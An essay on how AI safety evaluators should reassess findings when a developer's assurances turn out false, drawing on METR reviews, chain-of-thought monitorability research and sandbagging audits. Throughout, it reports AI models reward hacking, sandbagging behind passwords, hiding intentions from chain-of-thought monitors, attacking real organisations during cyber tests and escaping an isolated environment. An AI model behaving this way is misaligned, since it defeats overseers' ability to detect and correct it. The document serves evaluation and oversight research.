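# What AI safety researchers owe when they were misinformed about the system they studied

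## What safety researchers take on trust

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause harm and how people might prevent it. Much of the work involves testing whether a particular model can help someone build a weapon, break into a computer network, or deceive the people it works for. The companies that build the most capable models keep a great deal about them confidential, so a researcher who tests one works partly from her own observations and partly from what the company has told her. If something it told her was false, she has to find out which of her findings still hold, and she has to deal with the people who have already acted on them.

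The *developer* is the company that builds the *target system*, which is the AI model under study together with the tools, safeguards and environment it runs in. An *evaluator* is any person or body, inside or outside the developer, that tests the target system or reviews its safety. An *assurance* is a statement of fact by the developer that an evaluator relies on without verifying it. Some assurances matter little to a result, but others support a *load-bearing assumption*, without which a finding no longer follows from the evidence. To *certify* a piece of safety work is to tell others that they may rely on it for a stated decision.

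### Who does the work and who relies on it

Developers' own staff do most of the safety assessment of AI models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams assess what a model can do, then whether its safeguards are adequate. Third parties confirm or supplement that work.

The best-documented outside evaluator is METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. METR's *Evaluation reports* labels each evaluation either "Partnership" or "No company involvement", and METR takes no payment for any of them. METR (2026) also reviewed part of a risk report by the developer Anthropic and found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. A reviewer can catch that kind of error by comparing a summary with its data, but cannot check a statement about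 a model's training in the same way just by reading.

Governments run institutes for the same purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) brings together nine countries and the European Union. All of these bodies use contractors for some of their work. METR, for instance, pays programmers to complete its test tasks to learn how long a skilled person needs.

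Most people who use the results are further from the model than the researchers who produced them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among them. It proposes giving the full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted version to the public. Developers also cite outside results to show governments and customers that a model is safe enough to release. A false assurance given to an evaluator can therefore mislead people who read the evaluator's report without knowing that the assurance was given.

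### What evaluators cannot see

Outside evaluators often have what *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls black-box access. They can query the model and read its outputs, but they cannot inspect its internal workings. The developer supplies any other information, which the paper describes as limited and often unverifiable.

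Evaluators have to trust the developer even about which model they are testing. They receive a *checkpoint*, which is one saved version of a model, and training can continue after the handover, so customers may get a different version. Evaluators also cannot watch the training. They may receive a list of excluded topics but little information about which behaviour the developer rewarded. A low score on a dangerous task may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the developer has suppressed it. To help distinguish the two, some developers now provide a version without the usual restrictions, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Evaluators also depend on the developer to tell them which tools and code the model can access inside the company, and which filters and monitors apply to it.

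Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what outside researchers can see. Charnock and colleagues point out that even seeing the probabilities a model assigns to each word can let an outsider work out details of its architecture. Knowing a safety filter's settings would help an attacker get around it. Supervising outside access also takes staff time that a developer may not be able to spare.

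Outside evaluators also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or re-run failed ones.

A longer evaluation window would not let researchers check everything. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that further training might merely make models better at evading the developer's monitoring. METR called this "impossible to validate" in an ordinary pre-release evaluation because the check requires deep access to internal systems. Even developers, who have that access, can miss problems and give false assurances in good faith. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained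 against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes training errors that Anthropic's own staff overlooked for a long time.

### METR's table of assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Most evaluators say little about how much they depend on the developer. METR began to document this dependence in August 2025, when it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The public saw little of the checklist itself. Lucas Sato of METR said that METR had redacted details and specific wording from its report, and that the redactions did not affect the conclusions.

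In November 2025 METR published a summary of such assurances in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR wanted to know whether six more months of development along the existing trend could lead to AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, or to AI that acquires and defends its own resources beyond human control. The table pairs each key assumption with OpenAI's assertion supporting it.

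| What METR assumed | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information, and did not otherwise make METR's results misleading. | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its reasoning text. |
| The model's ability to underperform on purpose, or to tamper with tests, was unlikely to be a large jump over existing models. | The capabilities METR measured fit the trend expected from growth in training compute. OpenAI saw no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning text harder to monitor than METR would assume. |
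| METR's results agreed with the evidence that OpenAI's researchers had. | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results. It had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy opportunity to sabotage evidence gathering, safety or security at OpenAI. | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and let it perform no security-critical function without some human oversight. |
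| The assumptions behind a 20-hour ceiling on near-future capability were reasonable. | OpenAI had shared confidential information about them. |

Beneath the table METR stated that it had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed them true for the purposes of the assessment.

METR checked the model for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. It examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, using an automated monitor and manual review, and found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging. The monitor flagged seven runs, all false alarms. Alongside this result, METR cited OpenAI's assurance that it had not trained directly on the reasoning text in a way that would have discouraged the model from discussing such things. METR called its evidence on this point weak.

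It put more weight on the claim that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a modest, on-trend improvement and so unlikely to have acquired a new talent for deception. Part of the support came from METR's own tests, and part from OpenAI's expectations. (The published assurance about monitoring names GPT-5, oddly, and not the model under test.)

METR's main measurement was a "time horizon" of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. To check whether this figure was far too low, METR tried other software set-ups around the model, but they seemed to do worse. METR could not test techniques it had never heard of, so it needed OpenAI to say that it had not withheld any.

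METR had left sabotage inside AI companies largely out of scope, so the assurance about opportunities for sabotage has a narrower use. It helps in judging whether the model might have tampered with the evidence.

The ceiling matters most to the final judgement. METR extrapolated past growth to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, allowing for OpenAI having used a similar model internally 60 days before release. METR chose the 60-day figure before hearing from OpenAI on the subject. Confidential information then made it more confident in a final bound of 20 hours. METR argued that neither danger was likely below that level. Readers cannot retrace the step to 20 hours because the information supporting it is secret.

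METR had little time for checking during the evaluation. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to regard the second checkpoint as final, and on 12 November it warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

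Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and conditions of validity. The table does much of this. METR openly admits its dependence on OpenAI, and anyone who later learns that one of the statements was false can at least look up what it was used to support.

### Why chain-of-thought evidence depends on training

METR read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Evaluators search this text for signs of misconduct, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that doing so can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The chain of thought's value as evidence depends on a fact about training that evaluators cannot learn from the text.

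In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the grader sees only the final answer, a plan to cheat that appears in the chain of thought doesn't directly lower the score. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the chain of thought may therefore contain things that training penalises in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. For example, models have written "Let's hack" in their chain of thought before cheating.

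If the grader also reads the chain of thought, an attempt that announces the cheating scores worse than one that cheats without comment, so training can remove the announcement and leave the cheating in place. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), which disclosed that the company had accidentally scored some chains of thought, gives this as the reason for OpenAI's policy against doing so. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) cites earlier experiments which found that training on a monitor's feedback can badly degrade the monitor's performance.

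In a made-up example, an evaluator begins with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has a hidden aim, and a model without one never produces incriminating text. If a model with a hidden aim had a one in five chance of getting through the search without a trace, a clean search would lower the suspicion to about 2 per cent. If scoring had raised that chance to nine in ten, a clean search would lower the suspicion only to about 9 per cent, even though the transcripts would be identical.

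Scoring a model's reasoning can remove warning signs even if it penalizes very few attempts. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a hypothetical model that mentions power-seeking aims in one of every thousand scored attempts, and a grader that marks down only those attempts. The model might stop mentioning these aims without any change in a general measure of how readable its reasoning is.

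The damage is limited. Korbak and colleagues distinguish cases in which a model merely tends to think out loud from cases in which it has to, because the task is too hard to do without written working. A sabotage plan that needs long calculation may leave traces even after scoring, though Korbak and colleagues add that the incriminating part could remain hidden.

The opposite mistake is to treat an unscored chain of thought as reliable. Largely the same internal processes produce a model's answers and its reasoning, so training pressure on one can affect the other. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three openly available models on faulty rewards that scored only outputs. In one task the faulty reward favoured answers above a stated word limit. The models learned to write up to three times the limit while still reasoning in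 their chains of thought about how to stay within it. Across all the tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of the attempts that exploited the fault. These are small experiments with deliberately bad rewards, so the percentage can't be assumed to hold for commercial models. But they show that a chain of thought can be unreliable even when the claim that it was never scored is true.

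### An invented example

The following case is invented, numbers included. An outside team spends four weeks testing a developer's new programming model for concealed sabotage, meaning harm the model does on purpose and hides from its users. The team sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did with its evidence on AI agents inside four companies.

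For means, it instructs the model to slip hidden faults into code, and 12 of 100 attempts get past a reviewer. For motive, it reads the chain of thought from 500 ordinary programming tasks and finds no plan to sabotage anything. For opportunity, it asks the developer what the model can reach. The team concludes that there is no significant risk of concealed sabotage, and its report lists three assurances that it has not verified:

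- (A) The tested checkpoint is the one deployed.
- (B) The chain of thought was never scored in training.
- (C) The model has no unsupervised access to the developer's code.

The developer's board has the report when it approves the release. A bank that lets the model edit its payment software cites the report. Six weeks after publication, the team learns that B was false.

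## Establishing what was false and how it came to be false

The team in the invented example has learned that the developer's assurance about the chain of thought was false. Before rerunning any tests, the team should record the exact words of the assurance, the question they answered, the name and role of the person who gave it, and the date. Beside these, it should record what it now knows, who supplied the new information, and how that person learned it. METR's table for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max already provides part of such a record.

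The exact wording of the original statement matters because people misremember it. "We don't train on the chain of thought" describes a policy, while "no grader read the chain of thought when we trained this model" describes what happened. If a team heard the first and published the second, part of the error is its own. The team should also note how strong the new information is. A developer's published correction is stronger evidence than a passing remark by one engineer, and some corrections show only that nobody had good grounds for the original statement.

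The team should keep its own copies of the messages, the transcripts and the checkpoint identifier. It could lose messages in a chat channel shared with the developer when the channel closes. The team also needs to know the conditions of each test. A commentary in SC Media recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the test environment version, the actual network access, and the model and safeguard settings. Without this record, a team that learns of a fault months later has to reconstruct by hand which results it affected.

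The team should then ask the person who made the statement what it was based on, whether it was ever true, and who else received it. These should be questions rather than accusations, because the new information may be wrong or may concern a different model. The person may also be hearing of the problem for the first time, and an accusation is more likely to bring in lawyers than to prompt a search of the training logs. If an employee passed on the new information in confidence, the team must word its questions so that they don't reveal who it was. If people outside the study are at risk, the team should stop whatever endangers them before it asks for explanations.

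Suppose the contact in the invented case replies two days later. She had quoted company policy without asking the engineers who ran the training. They have now told her that a grader read the chain of thought in some programming tasks. The team knows that B was false and roughly why, but not yet how extensive the scoring was.

### Six origins of a false belief

The reason matters because it affects what the team should do next.

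| Origin | What happened | What it adds to the researcher's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The developer believed the statement on reasonable grounds, and was wrong. | Tell the developer, which may not know. Ask which other models or tests the same fault affected. |
| Internal miscommunication | Somebody at the developer knew the facts, but the person who answered did not. | Take the contact's other answers to the people who do the work. |
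| Outdated statement | The statement was true when the developer made it, and the facts changed later. | Find the date of the change and separate the results on either side of it. |
| Omission | Everything the developer said was true, but it left out a fact that the researcher needed. | Check what she asked, and whether her own report claims more than the developer told her. |
| Deliberate deception | The developer knew the statement was false, or meant her to draw a false conclusion. | Stop relying on the developer's other unverified statements. Look for evidence that it does not control. |
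| Agreed blinding | The researcher consented to work without certain facts. | Keep to the agreement, obtain the facts at the end, and mark which results she reached without them. |

These categories overlap. An omission can be an oversight or a choice. An outdated statement becomes an omission once the developer notices the change and does not report it.

If the training logs show that scoring began after the developer answered, the answer was outdated; if it began before, the answer was wrong from the start. The researcher then needs to find out who knew about the scoring. If an engineer knew but never saw the researcher's question, that suggests miscommunication, while a fault that nobody had noticed suggests honest error. To detect an omission, the researcher has to compare her question with the reply word for word.

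Deception is the hardest to establish, because it requires evidence of what the speaker knew, such as an earlier internal message that contradicts the statement. A series of errors that all make the developer look good is weaker evidence, since people check welcome news less carefully than unwelcome news. A prompt investigation counts in a developer's favour, but a slow one may only mean that the developer's lawyers are involved. Often a researcher can honestly record only that the origin of the error is unknown.

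### Claude Opus 4 and the question METR asked twice

In August 2025 METR began an outside review of a report in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of serious sabotage. METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist similar to the one OpenAI had answered about GPT-5. One item was the assumption that training had not directly penalised the model for reasoning about deception or other misconduct in its chain of thought.

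According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first said in its checklist answers that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details on this and four other subjects, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure "may not have been negligible", and revised parts of its report. Anthropic gave the checklist answers in confidence, so outsiders cannot judge how far off the first answer was.

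Anthropic (2025) wrote in the finished risk report that its training had applied some pressure that probably discouraged Opus 4 and an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning text. The company had no strict policy against this, and it reported "internal miscommunications" on the subject that became clear only when METR asked. By then it had moved away from the practice in two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it said that working with METR had sped up some of the changes. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, likewise credit the review process with supporting changes to training meant to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor.

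METR had also looked for signs of misrepresentation. It asked to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers, so that any contradictions might come out. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. METR had managed only one interview by publication, and it noticed no substantial inconsistency, but one interview is thin evidence. If the employee had contradicted the official answer, METR would still have had to find out whether the company had lied or merely failed to ask its own staff.

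Despite the miscommunication, METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it thought Anthropic was too confident that a model with bad motives would reveal them in its reasoning. METR argued that training could have taught Opus 4 not to write such motives down, and that the pressure on the chain of thought made this more plausible.

In 2026 the same kind of exposure recurred in Anthropic's models. According to Redwood Research, a technical error let the training signal depend on the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had affected fewer than one in ten thousand episodes of Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research attributes the Opus 4 case to unclear priorities rather than a technical error.

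If some of a developer's staff knew about a fault but didn't tell their colleagues, an evaluator can learn the truth by reaching the right engineer. If nobody noticed the fault, interviews will only produce more sincere wrong answers, and somebody has to inspect the training system. For example, Redwood Research suggests changing the chain of thought, leaving the rest of the attempt as it was, and checking whether the grader's score changes. It also argues that repeated accidents are evidence of inadequate processes. An honest developer can therefore still lose some of an evaluator's trust if its statements about training have turned out to be unreliable.

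### Test environments with an open connection

In another set of cases from 2026, developers shared the false belief. Anthropic and OpenAI both used hacking tests built by the company Irregular, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a practice network. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and three models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

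Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the connection, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, which would make it an honest error, but did not explain what each side had understood. The commentary in SC Media reports that OpenAI disclosed a similar case, and that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario. One supplier's mistake had affected more than one developer, so a researcher should ask who else received the same statement.

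The commentary also warns against confusing these cases with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that attack, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in its software, whereas Irregular's environment had been open from the start. Investigators need to look for the flaw and for other environments that share it after an escape, but after a misconfiguration they need to find out which past tests ran with the wrong settings.

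After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched for cases of its own, reviewing 141,006 test runs in all. It began on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, once it saw signs that models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified the three incidents. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

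That search covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have had internet access, which it identified using an AI agent. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that the search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an initial scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review by its model Claude. The wider search found no further incident of similar or greater severity. A search for the extent of an error relies on assumptions, which a team should record along with the result.

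A model can also mislead its testers when nobody at the developer has said anything false. In July Anthropic stated that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. Its evidence was that the models had written this in their chains of thought. Anthropic later withdrew the claim, saying that it should not have relied solely on what a model said it believed. When it reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. An automated monitor that read the chain of thought would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. The developer is then as misinformed as the evaluator, so the two have reason to investigate together, and they should treat the model's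 explanation of itself as more behaviour to test.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the missing detail

LMArena is a website where users compare the answers of two AI models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 a version of Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick ranked second there, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled that version "experimental", but many users took it for the one Meta had just released publicly, as Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts. They soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the ranked one.

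Meta had tuned the submitted version for conversation. The arena's rules did not expressly forbid this, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. LMArena nonetheless held Meta responsible for the confusion, saying in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model optimised for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, promised to add the released version, and changed its policy on submissions. The released version, once scored, ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

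On this evidence, the false impression came from an omission. The label was accurate, and the votes measured the submitted model correctly. Readers mistakenly applied the result to a different model, which they could hardly avoid without knowing how the two differed. This does not settle whether Meta expected that mistake, and LMArena's statement did not accuse Meta of lying. LMArena also contributed to the problem by publishing the rank under rules that left room for the misunderstanding. An evaluator in its position should correct what it has published and change what it asks developers. Here, it would have been enough to ask whether customers would get the submitted version.

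Even an accurate answer to that question can become outdated. METR (2026) addressed this in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It specified that its judgements applied to the versions of the report dated 11 February and 3 March, and promised to publish an updated review if the final public text contained changes that materially affected its opinions.

Revised risk estimates do not always show why a developer has changed its view. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low", its February rating, to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. A researcher who had cited the February rating would need to ask whether the models had changed since then or whether the first estimate had been too optimistic.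 If it had been too optimistic, results from before February would need another look too.

### Why intent matters less than it seems

The developer's motives don't affect what the transcripts can show. The invented team's clean search is equally weak evidence whether someone connected the grader to the chain of thought by accident or on purpose. A false statement undermines the findings that depended on it and leaves other measurements intact, whether it was an honest mistake or a lie.

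The developer's intent affects what else the team can believe. Suppose assurance B was false, and the team had given assurances A and C a 95 per cent chance each of being true, independently of each other. If B was an isolated slip, the chance that both A and C still hold is about 90 per cent. If the developer lied about B, the team might reasonably lower A and C to 60 per cent each, which makes the chance that both hold 36 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a lie should reduce trust more than an accident does, because a liar picks the statements that matter most to the conclusion, while an accident can affect more or less any statement. Miscommunication falls somewhere in between, since the same contact may have guessed at other answers too.

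Intent also matters for blame and for how people behave the next time something goes wrong. Redwood Research severely criticised Anthropic's processes but thanked the company for disclosing the errors, which seems right. If evaluators treat every false statement as a lie, developers' staff will learn to say less, and outsiders will find fewer of the errors. But a researcher who has good evidence of deception should not call it a misunderstanding to keep her access to the next model, because she would be giving a false assurance to everyone who relies on her.

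### Agreed blinding and debriefing

Researchers sometimes agree to work without facts that would normally be essential, because the point is to see whether they can discover them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one such exercise, which the UK government's AI Security Institute ran with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests unless the input contained a password. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had trained them.

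The blue team knew the rules of the game, including that some models might be underperforming and that the red team could add odd habits, such as switching languages, to distract it. A referee enforced the limits on both sides and judged the results. The two teams had also played a practice round, partly to check for information leaks between them.

After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. In a further 80 person-hours, when it was allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the normal ones too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

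After the game, the two teams examined the models together, with everything disclosed, and tried more methods. Taylor and colleagues keep these results separate from the game's results. They warn that a method's success after disclosure is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with it. A researcher who later learns the truth about a target system should likewise separate the results obtained before and after learning it.

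Their design was inspired by *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), in which auditors examined a model trained on invented documents about the biases of AI graders. The auditors could catch the resulting behaviour. In its review of the sabotage risk report, METR found this unsurprising, since the behaviour was broad and easy to trigger, and access to the training data could help reveal it. METR thought the success was little evidence that auditors would catch subtler or rarer misbehaviour. An audit result should include what the auditors were allowed to know, because readers need that to judge how hard the task was.

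Blinding differs from deception because the blue team consented to it. The team had agreed not to know particular facts for a limited time, with a referee to hold both sides to the rules. If the organisers had gone beyond that agreement and lied about, for example, the reference model they supplied as a known innocent, they would have deceived the team even though the study was blinded.

Psychologists have detailed rules for when consent is incomplete, because some of their experiments work only if the participants hold a false belief. According to the research methods textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) allows psychologists to deceive participants when the benefits outweigh the risks, no one can reasonably expect harm to the participants, and the research question cannot be answered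 without deception. Psychologists must explain the deception as early as is feasible and allow participants to withdraw their data. Some critics would forbid nearly all deception. The textbook cites the psychologist Diana Baumrind, who argued in 1985 that deception rules out truly informed consent and makes participants distrustful, and so less honest in their responses.

The explanation afterwards is called debriefing. Athabasca University's *Principle H* reproduces an older version of the association's rules, from 1982, which required investigators to try to remove any misconceptions that had arisen. Investigators who delayed debriefing had a special responsibility to ensure that the delay did not harm participants.

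An evaluator misinformed by a developer is much like a participant in a study that uses deception, except that no one weighed the deception in advance or planned a debriefing. She can still ask for a debriefing, in which the developer should tell her what was true, since when, who knew, and which of its other statements it has now checked. In a study with agreed blinding, the organisers should schedule the debriefing before work starts. They also have to track who receives interim results, because a board or customer who reads them has not agreed to the blinding.

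## Working out which findings survive

A debriefing gives the team the facts it needs to go back through its report. In the invented case, the team now knows that a grader read the chain of thought in some programming tasks, so assurance B was false. Some of the findings never depended on B, and others depended on it in ways that the report didn't mention. It would therefore probably be wrong either to withdraw the whole report or to correct only the sentence about training and leave the conclusions as they are.

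### Tracing each finding to its assumptions

The team lists every finding separately, including the minor ones, since a reader may have relied on any of them. It writes the evidence beside each finding, along with the assumptions that link the two. It then strikes out the false assumption and checks whether the finding still follows from what is left. If it doesn't, the team has to run a new test or settle for a weaker finding.

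The hard part is noticing unstated assumptions. One way to find them is to suppose that the finding and assurance B are both false, then ask whether the evidence could still look the same. If the model had a plan for sabotage and had learned not to write it down, the 500 chains of thought would still show no sign of it, so the finding about motive depends on B.

| Finding | Evidence | Assumptions it needs | After striking out B |
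|---|---|---|---|
| The model can get hidden faults past a reviewer. | 12 of 100 instructed attempts succeeded. The reviewer saw only the code. | The tested checkpoint is the deployed one (A). | Untouched |
| The model can do this no more than about 12 times in 100. | The same attempts, with no sign in the chain of thought that the model held back. | A and B | Unsupported |
| The model has no plan to sabotage its users' work. | 500 clean chains of thought. | A and B | Unsupported |
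| The model has little opportunity for sabotage at the developer. | The developer's answer about access. | C | Untouched by B, but C needs another look |
| There is no significant risk of concealed sabotage. | All of the above. | A, B and C | Unsupported |
| The developer never scored the chain of thought. | The contact's statement. | B itself | Refuted |

A finding is refuted if new information shows that it is wrong. It is unsupported if the evidence no longer establishes it, although it may still be true. It is untouched if it never depended on the false assumption. Only one finding in the table is refuted. The team still has no evidence that the model has a goal of sabotaging anything, and reporting that it does would be a new mistake.

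The top two lines use the same 100 attempts. The model got 12 faults past the reviewer, whatever happened in training. But 12 per cent is a ceiling on its ability only if it tried as hard as it could, which the team had checked by reading its chain of thought. A report that gives only "12 per cent" doesn't distinguish the two findings, so the team has to separate them before it can tell which one it may keep.

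METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives a real example of an unsupported conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion, though the risk may still be very low.

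### What a clean search is still worth

An "unsupported" finding could be anything from slightly weakened to worthless, so the team should estimate how much evidence its search of the 500 chains of thought still provides. Suppose, for illustration, that before the search there was a 10 per cent chance the model had a dangerous tendency, and that a harmless model never sets off the monitor, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that this time the monitor catches the tendency 90 per cent of the time if nobody scored the chain of thought, but only 30 per cent of the time if scoring has taught the model not to mention the tendency there.

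In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. All 900 harmless models pass the search.

| What the team believes about assurance B | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is true. | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| It has a 20% chance of being false. | 22 | 922 | 2.4% |
| It is false. | 70 | 970 | 7.2% |

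In the middle row, 80 of the dangerous models have unscored chains of thought, and 8 of those pass. The other 20 have scored chains of thought, and 14 of those pass. In general, if *p* is the chance before the search and *d* is the monitor's detection rate, the chance after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If the team thought that B had a 20 per cent chance of being false, it should have used the middle row before it learned the truth. The possibility that B is false accounts for well over half of the remaining danger, since 14 of the 22 dangerous models that pass have scored chains of thought. A clean search result would have given the team almost no sign that B was false. Of the 922 models that pass, 194 have scored chains of thought, so a clean result raises the chance that B is false only from 20 to 21 per cent.

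Once the team knows that B was false, the bottom row applies. The 7.2 per cent chance is more than six times the team's estimate when it trusted B, but it is still below the 10 per cent the team started with, so the clean search remains weak evidence in the model's favour.

The 30 per cent is the least reliable number here because nobody has measured it. The team should ask the developer how many training attempts were scored by a grader that could see the chain of thought, at what stage of training, and what the grader rewarded. It should not assume that the damage was limited to the scored programming tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, warns that supervising the chain of thought in training could affect evaluations even if the training and evaluation tasks are quite different. The calculation also assumes that scoring changed what the model writes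 but not its aims.

The team can work backwards from the risk the developer's board would accept to the detection rate a new test would have to show. If the board would accept a 2 per cent chance of a dangerous tendency, the monitor would have to catch about 82 of every 100 dangerous models. To measure the actual rate, the team could ask the developer to train a copy of the model to have a known harmful tendency, put the copy through the same scoring, and count how often the monitor catches it. If the developer saved a checkpoint before the scoring began, the team could also run the same search on the checkpoint and the later model and compare the results.

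It could also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the chain of thought. The code from the 500 tasks still exists, and someone can check it for hidden faults without reading the model's reasoning. If that check would catch half of all dangerous models, whether or not the monitor had caught them, a second clean result would lower the 7.2 per cent to about 3.7 per cent. It is doubtful that the two checks are independent in this way, though, because a model that keeps its plans out of its reasoning may also take more care over its code.

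### Trust in the remaining assurances

Assurances A and C came from the same developer as B, so the discovery about B should make the team less sure of them. The size of the effect depends on how much developers differ in how careful they are. Suppose 80 per cent of developers are careful, and 2 per cent of their assurances are false. The other 20 per cent are careless, and 30 per cent of their assurances are false.

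If 1,000 developers each give one assurance, and 800 are careful and give false assurances 2 per cent of the time while 200 are careless and do so 30 per cent of the time, the careful ones give 16 false assurances and the careless ones 60. An assurance from an unknown developer therefore has a 7.6 per cent chance of being false. Once an evaluator catches a developer in a false assurance, the chance that the developer is careless rises from 20 per cent to 79 per cent (60 out of 76). The chance that its next assurance is false is then about 24 per cent (79 per cent of 30 per cent plus 21 per cent of 2 per cent).

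On these numbers, the chance that A and C are both true falls from 87 to 59 per cent, so the finding about opportunity is less well supported even though nobody has found anything wrong with C. The team would have to check about eight more assurances, and find all of them true, before the chance that the next one is false fell back to its original level.

The model makes some strong assumptions:

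- Developers come in only two kinds.
- A developer takes the same care over every subject.
- Apart from the developer's general level of care, one false statement has nothing to do with another.
- An evaluator is as likely to hear of a careful developer's false statement as of a careless one's.

Real developers don't fit this neatly. Redwood Research, for example, did not treat Anthropic's scoring errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because it thought the company tried harder on the parts more central to its safety plan. False statements can also share a cause, so any other answer that the contact in the invented case based on policy alone deserves more suspicion than the 24 per cent suggests, while one that an engineer took from the logs deserves less.

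The assumption about who hears of false statements matters most when a developer reports its own error. Suppose careful developers find and disclose 80 per cent of their false statements, and careless ones only 20 per cent. The chance that the next assurance is false is then about 16 per cent after a voluntary disclosure, and about 28 per cent after an outsider finds an undisclosed error. An error that the developer discloses honestly and promptly should therefore reduce trust less than one an outsider finds, provided that careful developers are more likely to disclose this way. The case for leniency is stronger if the developer found the fault itself, reported it before anyone asked, stated how far it extended, and added a check that would catch it next time. It is weaker if the same kind of fault recurs.

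In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the report Anthropic published in August 2026 slightly reassured him. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones it described, and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. He said this reassurance held only if Anthropic had not left out the worst mistakes.

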